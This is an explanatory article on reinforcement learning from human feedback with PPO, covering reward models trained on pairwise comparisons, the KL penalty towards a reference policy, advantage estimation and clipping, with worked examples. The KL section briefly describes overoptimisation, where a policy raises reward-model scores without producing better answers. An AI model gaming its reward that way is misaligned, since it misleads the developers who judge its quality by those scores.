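# Reinforcement learning from human feedback with PPO: single scores, pairwise comparisons and the reference policy

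## How human judgements become a training signal for a language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare the model's answers, and a second network learns to predict which one they will pick. An algorithm, usually proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then adjusts the language model so that its answers score well with the second network. OpenAI credited RLHF when it released ChatGPT in 2022, and the method has since become one training stage among several. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, places it within "post-training", the work developers do on a model after it has learned to predict text from the web. Post-training now also includes reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer. RLHF deals mostly with qualities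 that are hard to check that way, such as tone and helpfulness.

### A language model as a policy

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the draw produces a token that marks the end. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is therefore a product with one factor per token:

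π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

If a model is asked for the capital of France and gives "Paris" a probability of 0.8, then gives the end marker a probability of 0.5, the one-word answer has a probability of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the prompt plus the text the model has written so far, and the action is the next token. So in RLHF, "the policy", written π, is the language model being trained. The problem is simpler than most in reinforcement learning because each episode consists of one prompt, one response and one score for the whole response. In a video game, by contrast, rewards arrive during play and each move changes what happens next.

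A language model trained only to predict web text is already a policy, but not a useful one for answering questions. Lambert gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model with no post-training, the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It produced George W. Bush's name, then continued with fragments about the governor of Florida, an online gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which had undergone RLHF and other post-training, produced two sentences about Bush and his terms of office and stopped.

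### Judging an answer is easier than specifying one

The method was first developed for simulated robots and video games. It is hard to write a formula for a good backflip or demonstrate one for a robot whose body is unlike a human's, but almost anyone can watch two attempts and pick the better one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of clips one or two seconds long, trained a reward model on their choices, and used it to teach a simulated robot to backflip with about an hour of feedback. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the method to text. They added a penalty, taken from earlier work on dialogue, for drifting away from the original model, and found that 5,000 comparisons were enough to change a model's style. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues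 (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, collected 64,832 comparisons of summaries. People preferred their 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times its size that had only been trained to imitate human-written summaries. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to a wide range of instructions and called the resulting model InstructGPT. ChatGPT was trained the same way, with small changes to the data.

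Stiennon and colleagues point out that training a model to imitate human-written examples treats all departures from an example alike. Inventing a fact and choosing a different synonym both lower the probability of the human text, but only the invented fact matters to a reader. Imitation also rewards the model for reproducing the bad examples in the data along with the good ones. Automatic formulas are little better. ROUGE, a standard measure for summaries, counts overlapping words and correlates poorly with people's opinions of a summary. Human comparisons also have a practical advantage. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in their survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that it is often much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

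People could also score each answer out of ten. Ziegler and colleagues tried absolute scores early on and found that people had trouble making fine distinctions consistently. In their tests with simulated tasks, comparisons were almost as informative as scores.

Easier judgements can still be unreliable. Labellers for Ouyang and colleagues agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. When Ziegler and colleagues trained a summariser on 60,000 judgements, it mostly copied whole sentences from the source. Copying is a safe way to be accurate, and some labellers seem to have used it as a quick sign of accuracy, so their judgements rewarded copying.

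### The three stages

Ouyang and colleagues set out the pipeline that later work treats as standard.

**Supervised fine-tuning** comes first. About 40 contractors wrote example answers, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts. This is ordinary next-token prediction on better text, and it gives the policy a sensible starting point. The results support the complaint about imitation. After one pass through the data, the fine-tuned models began to get worse by the usual measure, which is how well they predicted answers they had not trained on. Ouyang and colleagues still trained for 16 passes because people's ratings of the output kept improving.

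OpenAI next trained the reward model. The contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. OpenAI took a fine-tuned model, removed the layer that produces token probabilities, and had the network output a single score instead. Training adjusts the network so that the difference between two responses' scores predicts which one a person would choose, following the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the 1950s.

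**Reinforcement learning with PPO** is the last stage and needs no new human labels. For InstructGPT, it used 31,000 prompts. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and PPO raises the probability of tokens in responses that scored higher than expected and lowers it for the others. Developers can then collect new comparisons on the improved policy and repeat the last two stages, although most of InstructGPT's comparisons came from the supervised models.

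The results made the method well known. Labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a few worked examples in its prompt. A separate group of labellers, who had produced none of the training data, favoured InstructGPT at about the same rate, so the model had not merely learned the quirks of the labellers who trained it. But both groups came from the same vendors, and Ouyang and colleagues say that the model follows the preferences of a particular set of people, mostly their labellers and researchers.

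### Four networks in memory

During the PPO stage a training run usually holds four networks:

- The **policy** (π) writes the responses. Training changes it.
- The **reference policy** (π_ref) is a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning, normally the supervised model. It writes nothing. Its job is to supply the probability it would have given to each token the policy wrote.
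- The **reward model** reads the finished response and gives it a score. It too stays frozen while PPO runs.
- The **value model**, or critic, predicts from a partial response how much reward is still to come. It trains alongside the policy.

The policy, reference policy, reward model and value model all usually start from language models. Stiennon and colleagues started the value model as a copy of the reward model because the two have similar tasks, and Ouyang and colleagues did the same. Stiennon and colleagues also kept the value model's parameters separate from the policy's, because early updates to a shared network could damage what the policy had learned in pretraining. The networks can differ in size. OpenAI used a 6-billion-parameter reward model even for the largest InstructGPT model, which had 175 billion parameters, partly to save computation and partly because training a reward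 model that large could be unstable.

### KL divergence

The reference policy enters training through the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For a single prompt it is

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y | x) · log [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ],

where the sum runs over all possible responses y. In words: for each response, take the logarithm of how many times likelier it is under the policy than under the reference, and average those logarithms over the responses that the policy writes. The result is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

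Take a prompt with only two possible answers, "yes" and "no". The reference gives each 0.5, and after some training the policy gives "yes" 0.9 and "no" 0.1. With natural logarithms,

KL = 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368.

Swapping the two distributions gives 0.511, so KL divergence is not a true distance, even though people in the field often call it one. The order matters in practice because the divergence is much larger when the policy takes up an answer that the reference almost never gave than when it drops one that the reference often gave. If the reference gives "no" a probability of 0.001 and the policy raises it to 0.5, the divergence is 2.76. If the reference gives "no" a probability of 0.5 and the policy cuts it to 0.001, the divergence is only 0.69.

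Nobody can sum over every possible response to a real prompt, so the training code estimates the divergence from the responses that the policy actually wrote. It subtracts the estimate from the reward model's score r:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ].

The KL coefficient β sets the weight of the penalty. The logarithm can be negative for a single response (in the yes/no example, it is 0.588 for "yes" and −1.609 for "no"), but its average over many responses is the KL divergence. Stiennon and colleagues include the term to keep the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer and to keep its responses similar to the text the reward model was trained on. On other text, the scores may be wrong, and the policy can raise them without writing anything better, which is known as overoptimisation.

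### Baseline, sampling policy and reference policy

PPO compares the policy's output with three different things, and accounts of RLHF easily blur them.

| | What it is | When it changes | What PPO does with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | A number, predicted by the value model | From token to token, and as the value model trains | Subtracts it from the reward to get the advantage |
| Sampling policy (π_old) | The copy of the policy that wrote the current batch | With every new batch | Clips the update against it |
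| Reference policy (π_ref) | A frozen model, usually the supervised one | Not during an ordinary run | Penalises departures from it in the reward |

Suppose the policy samples a token with a probability of 0.25, which is recorded. The reference policy gives the same token a probability of 0.10, so the penalty for it is β × ln(0.25/0.10), or 0.92β. If the reward from this token onwards, including penalties, is 0.7 and the value model's prediction, used as the baseline, was 0.5, then the advantage in its simplest form is 0.2. Because the advantage is positive, PPO makes the token more likely. After a few small updates on the same batch, the token's probability is 0.28, which is 1.12 times the recorded 0.25. With clipping set at the common value of ε = 0.2, the PPO objective gives no benefit for further increases once this ratio passes 1.2. For the next batch, new sampling probabilities are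 recorded.

Subtracting a baseline makes the updates less noisy and, as Lambert shows, leaves their average direction unchanged so long as the baseline does not depend on the token chosen. Clipping limits how much one batch can change the model, but the changes can still add up over a run. A token whose probability rose by 20% in every batch would be about six times as likely after ten batches. Of the three methods, only the reference policy keeps the model close to a fixed point, and it does so by changing the objective.

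Much of the confusion comes from the name "KL penalty", which refers to two different penalties. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) tested one as an alternative to clipping and also wrote its weight as β. Their penalty measures the distance to the sampling policy, so it limits the size of each step. On seven simulated robotics tasks, its best normalised score was 0.74, compared with 0.82 for clipping. That result doesn't apply to the RLHF penalty, which measures the distance to a fixed reference model.

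### Two questions about the design

The reward model learns from people's comparisons between answers, but PPO uses it to score single answers. Suppose it gives two answers to one prompt scores of 3 and 1, and two answers to another prompt scores of −4 and −6. The gap is 2 both times, so the predicted chance that a person picks the higher-scoring answer is 88% for both prompts. Adding 100 to both scores for one prompt would not change either prediction, so comparisons within a prompt can't be used to detect such a constant. Ouyang and colleagues shift all scores by the same amount so that the contractors' own answers average zero, but this leaves the differences between prompts unchanged. PPO still treats the 3 and the −4 as if they were on a common scale, unless the value model predicts the difference and cancels it.

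The other question is how much penalising the policy's distance from a reference policy limits what the trained model can express and how well PPO can optimise it. The penalty guards against a faulty reward model by keeping the policy close to a model that training is supposed to improve on. Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations in 2026 still use it, while many developers who adapted the same code to train reasoning models have switched it off.

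## Collecting comparisons and training the reward model

To train a reward model, a developer first has to decide what to ask people. Raters can score a single answer, say from 1 to 7, which gives a pointwise label. Or they can pick the better of two answers to the same prompt, which gives a pairwise label.

### Scores or preferences

Scores carry more information than comparisons and need fewer judgements. Scoring five answers to a prompt takes five judgements, while comparing every pair takes ten. Where accurate labels are plentiful, as when a program checks the answer to a mathematics problem, labelling single answers is the obvious choice. Scores are harder to use when people have to decide for themselves what each score means. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had people and GPT-3.5-Turbo score the same answers from 1 to 7. The people gave a large share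 of the answers a 7, while GPT-3.5-Turbo gave a 7 to fewer than 5% of them. If raters use the scale differently, a reward model trained without rater identities can only treat the differences as noise.

Bansal and colleagues also collected direct choices between the same answers. In 58% of 500 human comparisons, the choice did not match the order implied by the scores. This figure includes cases where two answers got the same score and the rater still preferred one, so it overstates how often people contradicted themselves. Some of the conflict was real, though. Raters gave higher scores to denser answers but favoured accuracy when they saw two answers side by side. The format also affected which training method looked better. The researchers trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores and another on its choices, and used each to pick the best of several answers. When people judged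 by comparing answers, the model trained on choices improved the win rate by 11.2 points and the one trained on scores by 5.3. When people judged by scoring, the gains were 4 and 5 points respectively.

There is also a principled argument for numbers. Correcting a spelling mistake and removing dangerous medical advice might each win nearly 100% of comparisons, so a reward model trained on choices would value them about equally. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that no algorithm that sees only choices can always find the language model a developer would most prefer. Training trades gains on one prompt against losses on another, and choices don't measure the size of either. They propose that labellers still compare two answers, but also state how much they would pay to replace the worse one with the better one. They collected more than 25,000 of these judgements,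 which took labellers roughly 6–10% longer than plain choices. A model trained on the stated payments predicted unseen ones with 56% less squared error than a model trained on choices, which is unsurprising because only the first had learned from payments. Better results on benchmarks such as Arena-Hard are more persuasive evidence for training on payments. However, labellers never had to pay the amounts they stated.

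Developers can also use both kinds of label. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, trained one network with two outputs, one that learned from choices and one that learned to predict scores for attributes such as correctness and verbosity. After joint training, the output that learned from choices worked about as well alone as the average of the two, so the scores seem to have helped mainly by improving the network's internal representation of answers. Scores could not simply replace choices, because good attribute scores are harder to collect.

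Most large datasets therefore record choices, but they can be built in very different ways. Bai and colleagues (2022) describe Anthropic's dataset in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which was built very differently, used specialists for code, science and languages other than English.

| | What people labelled | Agreement |
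|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | 64,832 comparisons of summaries | 77% between labellers and researchers, 73% among researchers |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Rankings of 4–9 answers to each of 33,000 prompts | 73% among training labellers, 77% among a separate group |
| Bai and colleagues | About 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmfulness | About 63% between researchers and crowdworkers |
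| Bansal and colleagues | About 6,000 human scores and choices | 63% on choices, with "equal" allowed; an average gap of 1.08 on scores from 1 to 7 |
| *HelpSteer3-Preference* | 40,476 comparisons | Weighted kappa of 0.89 |

Two people choosing at random between two answers would agree half the time, so these percentages make agreement look stronger than it is. Kappa corrects for this by setting chance agreement at 0 and perfect agreement at 1. On that scale, 73% is about 0.46 and 63% is about 0.26. The 0.89 for *HelpSteer3-Preference* isn't directly comparable, because weighted kappa counts near misses on a graded scale as partial agreement.

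Raters' choices also reflect only what they notice. Bai and colleagues told their crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful but did not expect them to check many facts. The crowdworkers often preferred answers with broken web links.

### The Bradley-Terry model

Statisticians originally used the Bradley-Terry model to rank competitors such as sports teams. In the form that Lambert gives, every item has a positive strength p, and the first of two items wins with probability p₁ / (p₁ + p₂). Writing each strength as e^r lets the score r be any number, positive or negative, and the formula becomes

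P(y₁ preferred) = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Suppose the reward model gives one answer a score of 2.1 and another 1.4. Exponentiating the scores gives strengths of 8.17 and 4.06, and 8.17 / 12.22 is 0.67, so the model predicts that a person will pick the first answer 67% of the time. The difference between the scores alone gives the same result, since σ(0.7) = 0.67.

Training looks for the scores that make people's actual choices as probable as possible. For a prompt x with a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, the loss is

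L = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)),

averaged over all the comparisons. If the person picks the answer that scored 2.1, the loss is 0.40. If they pick the other one, it is 1.10. The gradient pushes the winner's score up and the loser's score down with equal force, and the force is the probability that the model had given to the outcome that did not happen: 0.33 in the first case and 0.67 in the second. A confident mistake therefore moves the scores most.

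The Bradley-Terry model has far more data per competitor in a sports league than in RLHF. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, contrast reward modelling with Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between answers from competing language models. The site had collected 1.7 million comparisons of 130 models, an average of more than 26,000 per model. In a typical reward modelling dataset, each answer appears in only one comparison. That is too little data to estimate a separate score for every answer, and such scores would be no use for new answers anyway. The network has to learn features that many answers share. Sun and colleagues prove that its predictions approach the true preference probabilities as data grows, if the true reward varies smoothly with those features.

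Ranking several answers produces more comparisons for less labeling effort. Four ranked answers contain 6 pairs, and nine contain 36. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all these pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass over the data, because each answer appeared in several closely related examples. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together, which also let them run the network only once per answer.

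Splitting a ranking into pairs wastes some information, since the pairs are not independent. The Plackett-Luce model instead treats the whole ranking as a series of choices: the best of all the answers, then the best of those left, and so on. If three answers have scores of 2.1, 1.4 and 0, the probability of ranking them in that order is 0.62 × 0.80 = 0.50. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) shows that both methods converge on the right reward when the model's assumptions hold, but that fitting whole rankings gives more precise estimates from the same large dataset.

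### Why scores for different prompts are not comparable

Take any reward model r and add a prompt shift δ(x), a number that can differ from prompt to prompt but is the same for every answer to one prompt:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + δ(x).

The difference between two answers to the same prompt is then

r′(x, y_w) − r′(x, y_l) = [r(x, y_w) + δ(x)] − [r(x, y_l) + δ(x)] = r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l).

The loss depends only on this difference, so r and r′ have the same loss on every comparison, however large the dataset. The gradient from each comparison pushes the two scores in opposite directions with equal force, so no label pushes their average up or down. The overall level of the scores for a prompt depends on the network's starting weights and on what it learns from other prompts.

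Reward models that differ only by a prompt-dependent shift δ(x) are equivalent as objectives. The shift changes every policy's average score on prompt x by the same amount, so it doesn't affect which policy scores higher. It can still distort PPO's updates when the value model fails to predict it.

The usual remedy is to shift all the scores together. Stiennon and colleagues shifted theirs so that human-written reference summaries averaged zero, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests subtracting a running mean during training. Both methods keep the scores in a convenient range, but neither removes a prompt shift. In the earlier example, where the answers to one prompt scored 3 and 1 and the answers to another scored −4 and −6, subtracting the same number from all four leaves the prompts' average scores 7 points apart. Subtracting the score of a reference answer to the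 same prompt would remove the shift, because both scores include δ(x). But any error in the reference answer's score would then affect the score of every other answer to that prompt.

A penalty during training can also set the level. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) adds λ(r(y_w) + r(y_l))² to the loss, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero when the two scores sum to zero, so in the example it pulls both pairs towards 1 and −1 without needing to change the gap of 2. The resulting reward model, trained to judge mathematical reasoning, clearly separated good answers from bad ones. But the penalty gives no information about which prompts got better answers, because it pulls each pair's scores towards being centred on zero, whether both answers are excellent or both are terrible.

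Only a different kind of label can supply that information. Pointwise scores can, if raters use the scale consistently. Comparisons between answers to different prompts can too. Sun and colleagues see no inherent advantage in restricting comparisons to one prompt, although a rater may find it odd to compare a poem with a tax calculation. The payments that Whitfill and Slocum collected add a scale for the differences between scores, but they can't determine the level, because the loss used with them also depends only on those differences.

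A score of 2.1 therefore means nothing by itself. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends a separate calibration step before treating a single score as a measure of confidence, for example to decide whether a response is safe to show.

### Where people do not fit the model

According to Sun and colleagues, the Bradley-Terry formula assumes that every answer has a fixed true value, that each rater sees this value with a personal bias, and that the differences between biases follow a logistic distribution, which is a bell-shaped curve. The exact curve matters least of these assumptions, since using a normal distribution instead gives the older Thurstone model, which makes similar predictions. Whitfill and Slocum found that their labellers' payments were more tightly bunched than a logistic curve, and they treat this as evidence against Bradley-Terry. The evidence is weak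 if the payments come from many different pairs, because their spread then also depends on how much the pairs themselves differ in quality.

The assumption of a single true value is harder to defend. It implies that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should tend to prefer A to C. Groups can break this rule even when every member follows it. Suppose three raters rank three answers, from best to worst, as A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce that cycle. The best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts an even split for every pair, although the raters split two to one.

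Ties are a simpler problem, which developers mostly avoid by discarding data. Bansal and colleagues removed pairs that a rater had marked "equal", and Bai and colleagues dropped every comparison where the crowdworker expressed only the weakest preference. The reward model then never learns directly that two answers are equally good. Counting a tie as half a win for each answer would be enough to bring their scores closer. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) instead extends the Bradley-Terry model to treat a tie as a third outcome. It reports benefits, but had no human-labelled dataset that contained ties.

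Disagreement between raters can mean that some are careless or that they want different things. To account for carelessness, Liu, Shi and Sun describe models that multiply the score difference by a reliability factor for each rater. With a difference of 0.7, a rater with a factor of 2 would pick the better answer 80% of the time, and one with a factor of 0.5 only 59% of the time. Reliability factors don't help if half the raters want short answers and the other half want long ones. An ordinary reward model fitted to their pooled choices would give length no weight, even though every rater cares about it. Some newer models learn different rewards for different people or groups, but someone still has to decide whose reward the policy should maximise.

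*The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) found that, for summarisation, reward models trained on pairs with a range of rater agreement led to better summaries than those trained only on pairs where raters agreed. One plausible reason is that a dataset of clear-cut cases has no examples of small differences, which the reward model has to detect once the policy is good.

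### Which pairs to label

Generating another answer costs much less than paying someone to judge it. Sixteen answers to one prompt form 120 possible pairs, so a developer can generate many answers and have people label only a few of the pairs.

Statistical theory gives a rule for choosing which pairs to compare. If the predicted probability that one answer wins is p, the information in the comparison is proportional to p(1 − p), multiplied by a factor that grows with the difference between the two answers' features. The first factor is 0.25 for an even contest, 0.22 for the 67% example and 0.05 when p is 95%. Other things equal, a near-certain comparison therefore gives about a fifth as much information as an even one. The second factor is small for near-duplicates, which are even contests but reveal nothing about what people value. Liu, Shi and Sun note that the same reasoning can also be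 used to choose raters.

More comparisons can't make up for a poor choice of which answers to compare. Zhu and colleagues construct cases in which a policy that always picks the highest-scoring answer stays worse than the best policy by a fixed margin, no matter how many comparisons the reward model learned from. This happens because the dataset rarely covers some answers, and their scores can be too high by chance.

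*Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026) presents a method for choosing pairs before collecting any labels, which suits companies that send out annotation work in large batches. The method selects comparisons for their expected effect on the final policy, whereas earlier methods mostly aimed for accurate rewards or rankings. It needed fewer labels than common selection rules in simulations and on two text datasets, film reviews and Anthropic's comparisons. Han, Goyal and Ma tested it with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, so the evidence that it would help with PPO is indirect.

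When labelling continues during training, developers can also change how they generate the answers. They usually sample both answers in a pair from the current policy. In *PILAF*, Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025) instead draw some pairs from two altered versions of it, one moved further from the reference policy and the other back towards it. They prove that, to a first approximation, learning from these comparisons improves the policy in the same direction as the true reward would. In one version of their experiments, which also used DPO, this reduced labelling and computing by over 40%. However, a reward model replaced the human labellers, and because it gave each answer a single score, its preferences could never form a cycle.

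Fresh comparisons also matter because more of the policy's answers get high scores as it improves. Bai and colleagues found that their reward model was less accurate when both answers in a pair had high scores. Better answers may be harder to tell apart, they are rare in the early data, and two high scores tend to be close together. The team therefore updated its models about once a week for five weeks and collected 22,000 comparisons of the newer models' answers.

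### Judging a reward model

The standard test of a reward model is its accuracy on comparisons it did not train on. Ouyang and colleagues divided their labellers into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. The reward models predicted 72.4% of choices by labellers in the training groups and 69.6% of choices by labellers in the held-out group, so most of what the models had learned carried over to new people.

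A reward model with 72.4% accuracy may still have room to improve, even though labellers agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time. The limit depends on how the disagreement is spread across pairs. If labellers were unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, no model could beat 73%. But if every pair divided them 84 to 16, two labellers would still agree 73% of the time, and a model that always predicted the majority choice would be right 84% of the time. Finding out which case is closer to the truth requires several labels per pair, and most datasets have one.

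A reward model is well calibrated if the gap between two answers' scores correctly predicts how often the higher-scoring answer wins, which accuracy does not measure. When the gap is 0.7, the higher-scoring answer should win about 67% of the time. Bai and colleagues found that reward models trained only on helpfulness were very well calibrated. Those trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness were slightly underconfident, so the higher-scoring answer won more often than predicted. These results cover answers like those in the training data, and the team found that scores became unreliable when reinforcement learning pushed them much higher.

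Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to put answers in the right order, so a binary classifier can replace the Bradley-Terry model. That is true for picking the best of several finished answers, but PPO maximises an average score, so the size of the gaps matters too. Suppose two reward models put three answers in the same order, but one scores them 0, 1 and 1.5 and the other 0, 1 and 10. A policy that always writes the middle answer averages 1 under either model. A policy that writes the worst answer half the time and the best answer the other half averages 0.75 under the first model and 5 under the second, so which policy scores higher depends on the reward model.

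The most direct and most expensive test of a reward model is to train a policy with it and ask people to judge the results. Using the reward model to pick the best of several answers is cheaper and needs no reinforcement learning. Researchers often save money on the judging too. Zhang and colleagues ran both PPO and best-of-several tests but used a larger reward model in place of people, so their results are only as trustworthy as that model.

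## Computing advantages and updating the model with PPO

A reward model gives one score to a whole response, while training changes the probabilities of single tokens. PPO has to work out from that score which tokens to make more likely, and by how much. It does so in rounds:

1. The policy writes responses to a batch of prompts, and the software records the probability of every token it drew.
2. The reward model scores each finished response.
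3. The training code subtracts the KL penalty, token by token.
4. Comparing the value model's predictions with the rewards gives each token an advantage.
5. The policy takes one or more clipped gradient steps on the batch.
6. The value model trains on the rewards that actually arrived.

The updated policy then writes the next batch.

### The policy gradient

Training tries to raise the average reward for a prompt x,

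J = Σ π(y | x) · R(x, y),

where the sum runs over all possible responses and R is the score minus the KL penalty. As with the KL divergence, the sum has too many terms to compute, so PPO needs a gradient that it can estimate from samples. Lambert derives one from a fact of calculus: the gradient of log π is the gradient of π divided by π, so ∇π = π · ∇log π. Substituting this gives

∇J = Σ π(y | x) · R(x, y) · ∇log π(y | x).

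This is an average over the responses that the policy writes, and a batch of responses gives an estimate of it. The term ∇log π(y | x) is the direction in which to move the model's weights to make response y more likely, and R sets how far to move. Because the probability of a response is a product over tokens, its logarithm is a sum, and the gradient splits into one term per token. A token can't affect rewards that came before it, so each term needs only G, the total reward from that token onwards:

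∇J = E[ Σ G_t · ∇log π(y_t | x, y_<t) ],

where E stands for the average over sampled responses and y_<t for the tokens before position t.

The estimate is right on average but noisy. If all scores are positive, every sampled response pushes its own probability up, including the bad ones. Subtracting a baseline b from G reduces the noise. The baseline can depend on the prompt and the text so far, which together form the state s, as long as it doesn't depend on the next token a. Its average effect on the gradient is then

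Σ π(a | s) · b(s) · ∇log π(a | s) = b(s) · Σ ∇π(a | s) = b(s) · ∇1 = 0.

The last step works because the probabilities of all possible next tokens always add up to 1, and the gradient of a constant is zero. The KL penalty inside R also has a gradient, because it contains π, but that gradient averages to zero by the same argument. The code can therefore treat R as a fixed number.

A prompt with two possible answers shows how much a baseline helps. Suppose the policy gives "yes" and "no" a probability of 0.5 each, and a single weight controls the choice, so that ∇log π is 0.5 for "yes" and −0.5 for "no". A positive update to the weight makes "yes" more likely.

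| Scores for "yes" and "no" | Baseline | Update after "yes" | Update after "no" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 1 | 0 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 and 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 103 and 101 | 0 | 51.5 | −50.5 | 0.5 |
| 103 and 101 | 102 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The average update is the same in every row, but without a baseline, half the samples move the model in the wrong direction, and shifting a prompt's scores by 100 makes the updates about fifty times noisier. PPO relies on the baseline to remove that shift.

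### An advantage for every token

In PPO the baseline comes from the value model, which gives a prediction V at every token. The simplest advantage is the reward that arrived minus the prediction, G − V. It is unbiased, but it includes all the luck of everything the policy wrote afterwards. The alternative is to look only one token ahead and let the value model's next prediction stand in for the rest:

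δ_t = r_t + γ · V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t).

Here r_t is the reward at token t, and γ discounts later rewards. RLHF nearly always sets γ to 1 because the score applies to the whole response. Bootstrapping means using the value model's later predictions in place of rewards, which reduces noise but introduces the value model's errors.

Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) mixes the two. It takes the estimates that look one token ahead, two tokens ahead and so on, and gives each one λ times the weight of the one before. The sum simplifies to

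A_t = δ_t + γλ · δ_{t+1} + (γλ)² · δ_{t+2} + …

At λ = 0 only the one-token estimate remains, while at λ = 1 the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving G − V. Lambert gives λ = 0.95 as a common default for language models.

For example, a three-token response might receive a reward model score of 1 at its last token, with a KL coefficient of 0.05.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
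| log(π / π_ref) | 0.4 | −0.2 | 1.0 |
| KL penalty | 0.02 | −0.01 | 0.05 |
| Score | | | 1.00 |
| Reward r | −0.02 | 0.01 | 0.95 |
| Value V | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| δ | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Advantage (λ = 0.95) | 0.415 | 0.353 | 0.15 |

The code works backwards from the last token. Nothing follows that token, so its δ and its advantage are both 0.95 − 0.8 = 0.15. For the second token, δ is 0.01 + 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.21, and the advantage is 0.21 + 0.95 × 0.15 = 0.353. For the first, δ is −0.02 + 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.08, and the advantage is 0.08 + 0.95 × 0.353 = 0.415.

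The response ended better than the value model had predicted at any point, so all three tokens get positive advantages. Most of the second token's advantage comes from the predicted reward rising from 0.6 to 0.8 once the policy had written it. With λ = 0 the advantages would be 0.08, 0.21 and 0.15, and with λ = 1 they would be 0.44, 0.36 and 0.15.

### The clipped update

The policy gradient assumes that the current policy wrote the responses. That is only true for the first gradient step on a batch. After it, the policy has moved away from the sampling policy π_old. PPO corrects for the difference by weighting each token by its probability ratio,

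ρ = π(y_t | x, y_<t) / π_old(y_t | x, y_<t),

and then maximises, averaged over tokens,

min( ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ).

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest endpoint. At the first step every ratio is 1, so the gradient is the ordinary policy gradient with A in place of G.

Suppose the policy sampled the first token with a probability of 0.20, and a few steps later the probability is 0.26. The ratio is 1.3. With ε = 0.2 and an advantage of 0.415, the unclipped term is 1.3 × 0.415 = 0.539 and the clipped term is 1.2 × 0.415 = 0.498. PPO takes the smaller one, 0.498. Small changes to the probability don't change the clipped term, so its gradient is zero and this token's term no longer contributes to raising the token's probability.

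If the advantage were −0.415, the two terms would be −0.539 and −0.498. The smaller is now the unclipped term, which still has a gradient, so PPO keeps lowering the probability. Clipping therefore removes a token's gradient only once its probability has moved far enough up for a positive advantage, or down for a negative one. If the probability has moved the wrong way, the gradient remains and can bring it back.

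The ratio can still rise above 1.2 with clipping, because all tokens share the same weights and updates for other tokens can raise this token's ratio too. This is one way it can reach 1.3.

The value model then trains to reduce ½(V − target)². The target can be the actual reward from each token onwards, which in the example is 0.94, 0.96 and 0.95. It can also be the GAE advantage plus the old prediction, which gives 0.915, 0.953 and 0.95. Many implementations also clip the value model's changes, much as they clip the policy's.

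### Judging each response alone

The three advantages depend on the response's own score, its own penalties and the value model's predictions for its own text. They would be the same if the policy had also written five other answers to the prompt. PPO's advantages are pointwise in this sense, although the reward model that produces the scores learned only from pairs. PPO compares each response with a prediction of how well the policy usually does.

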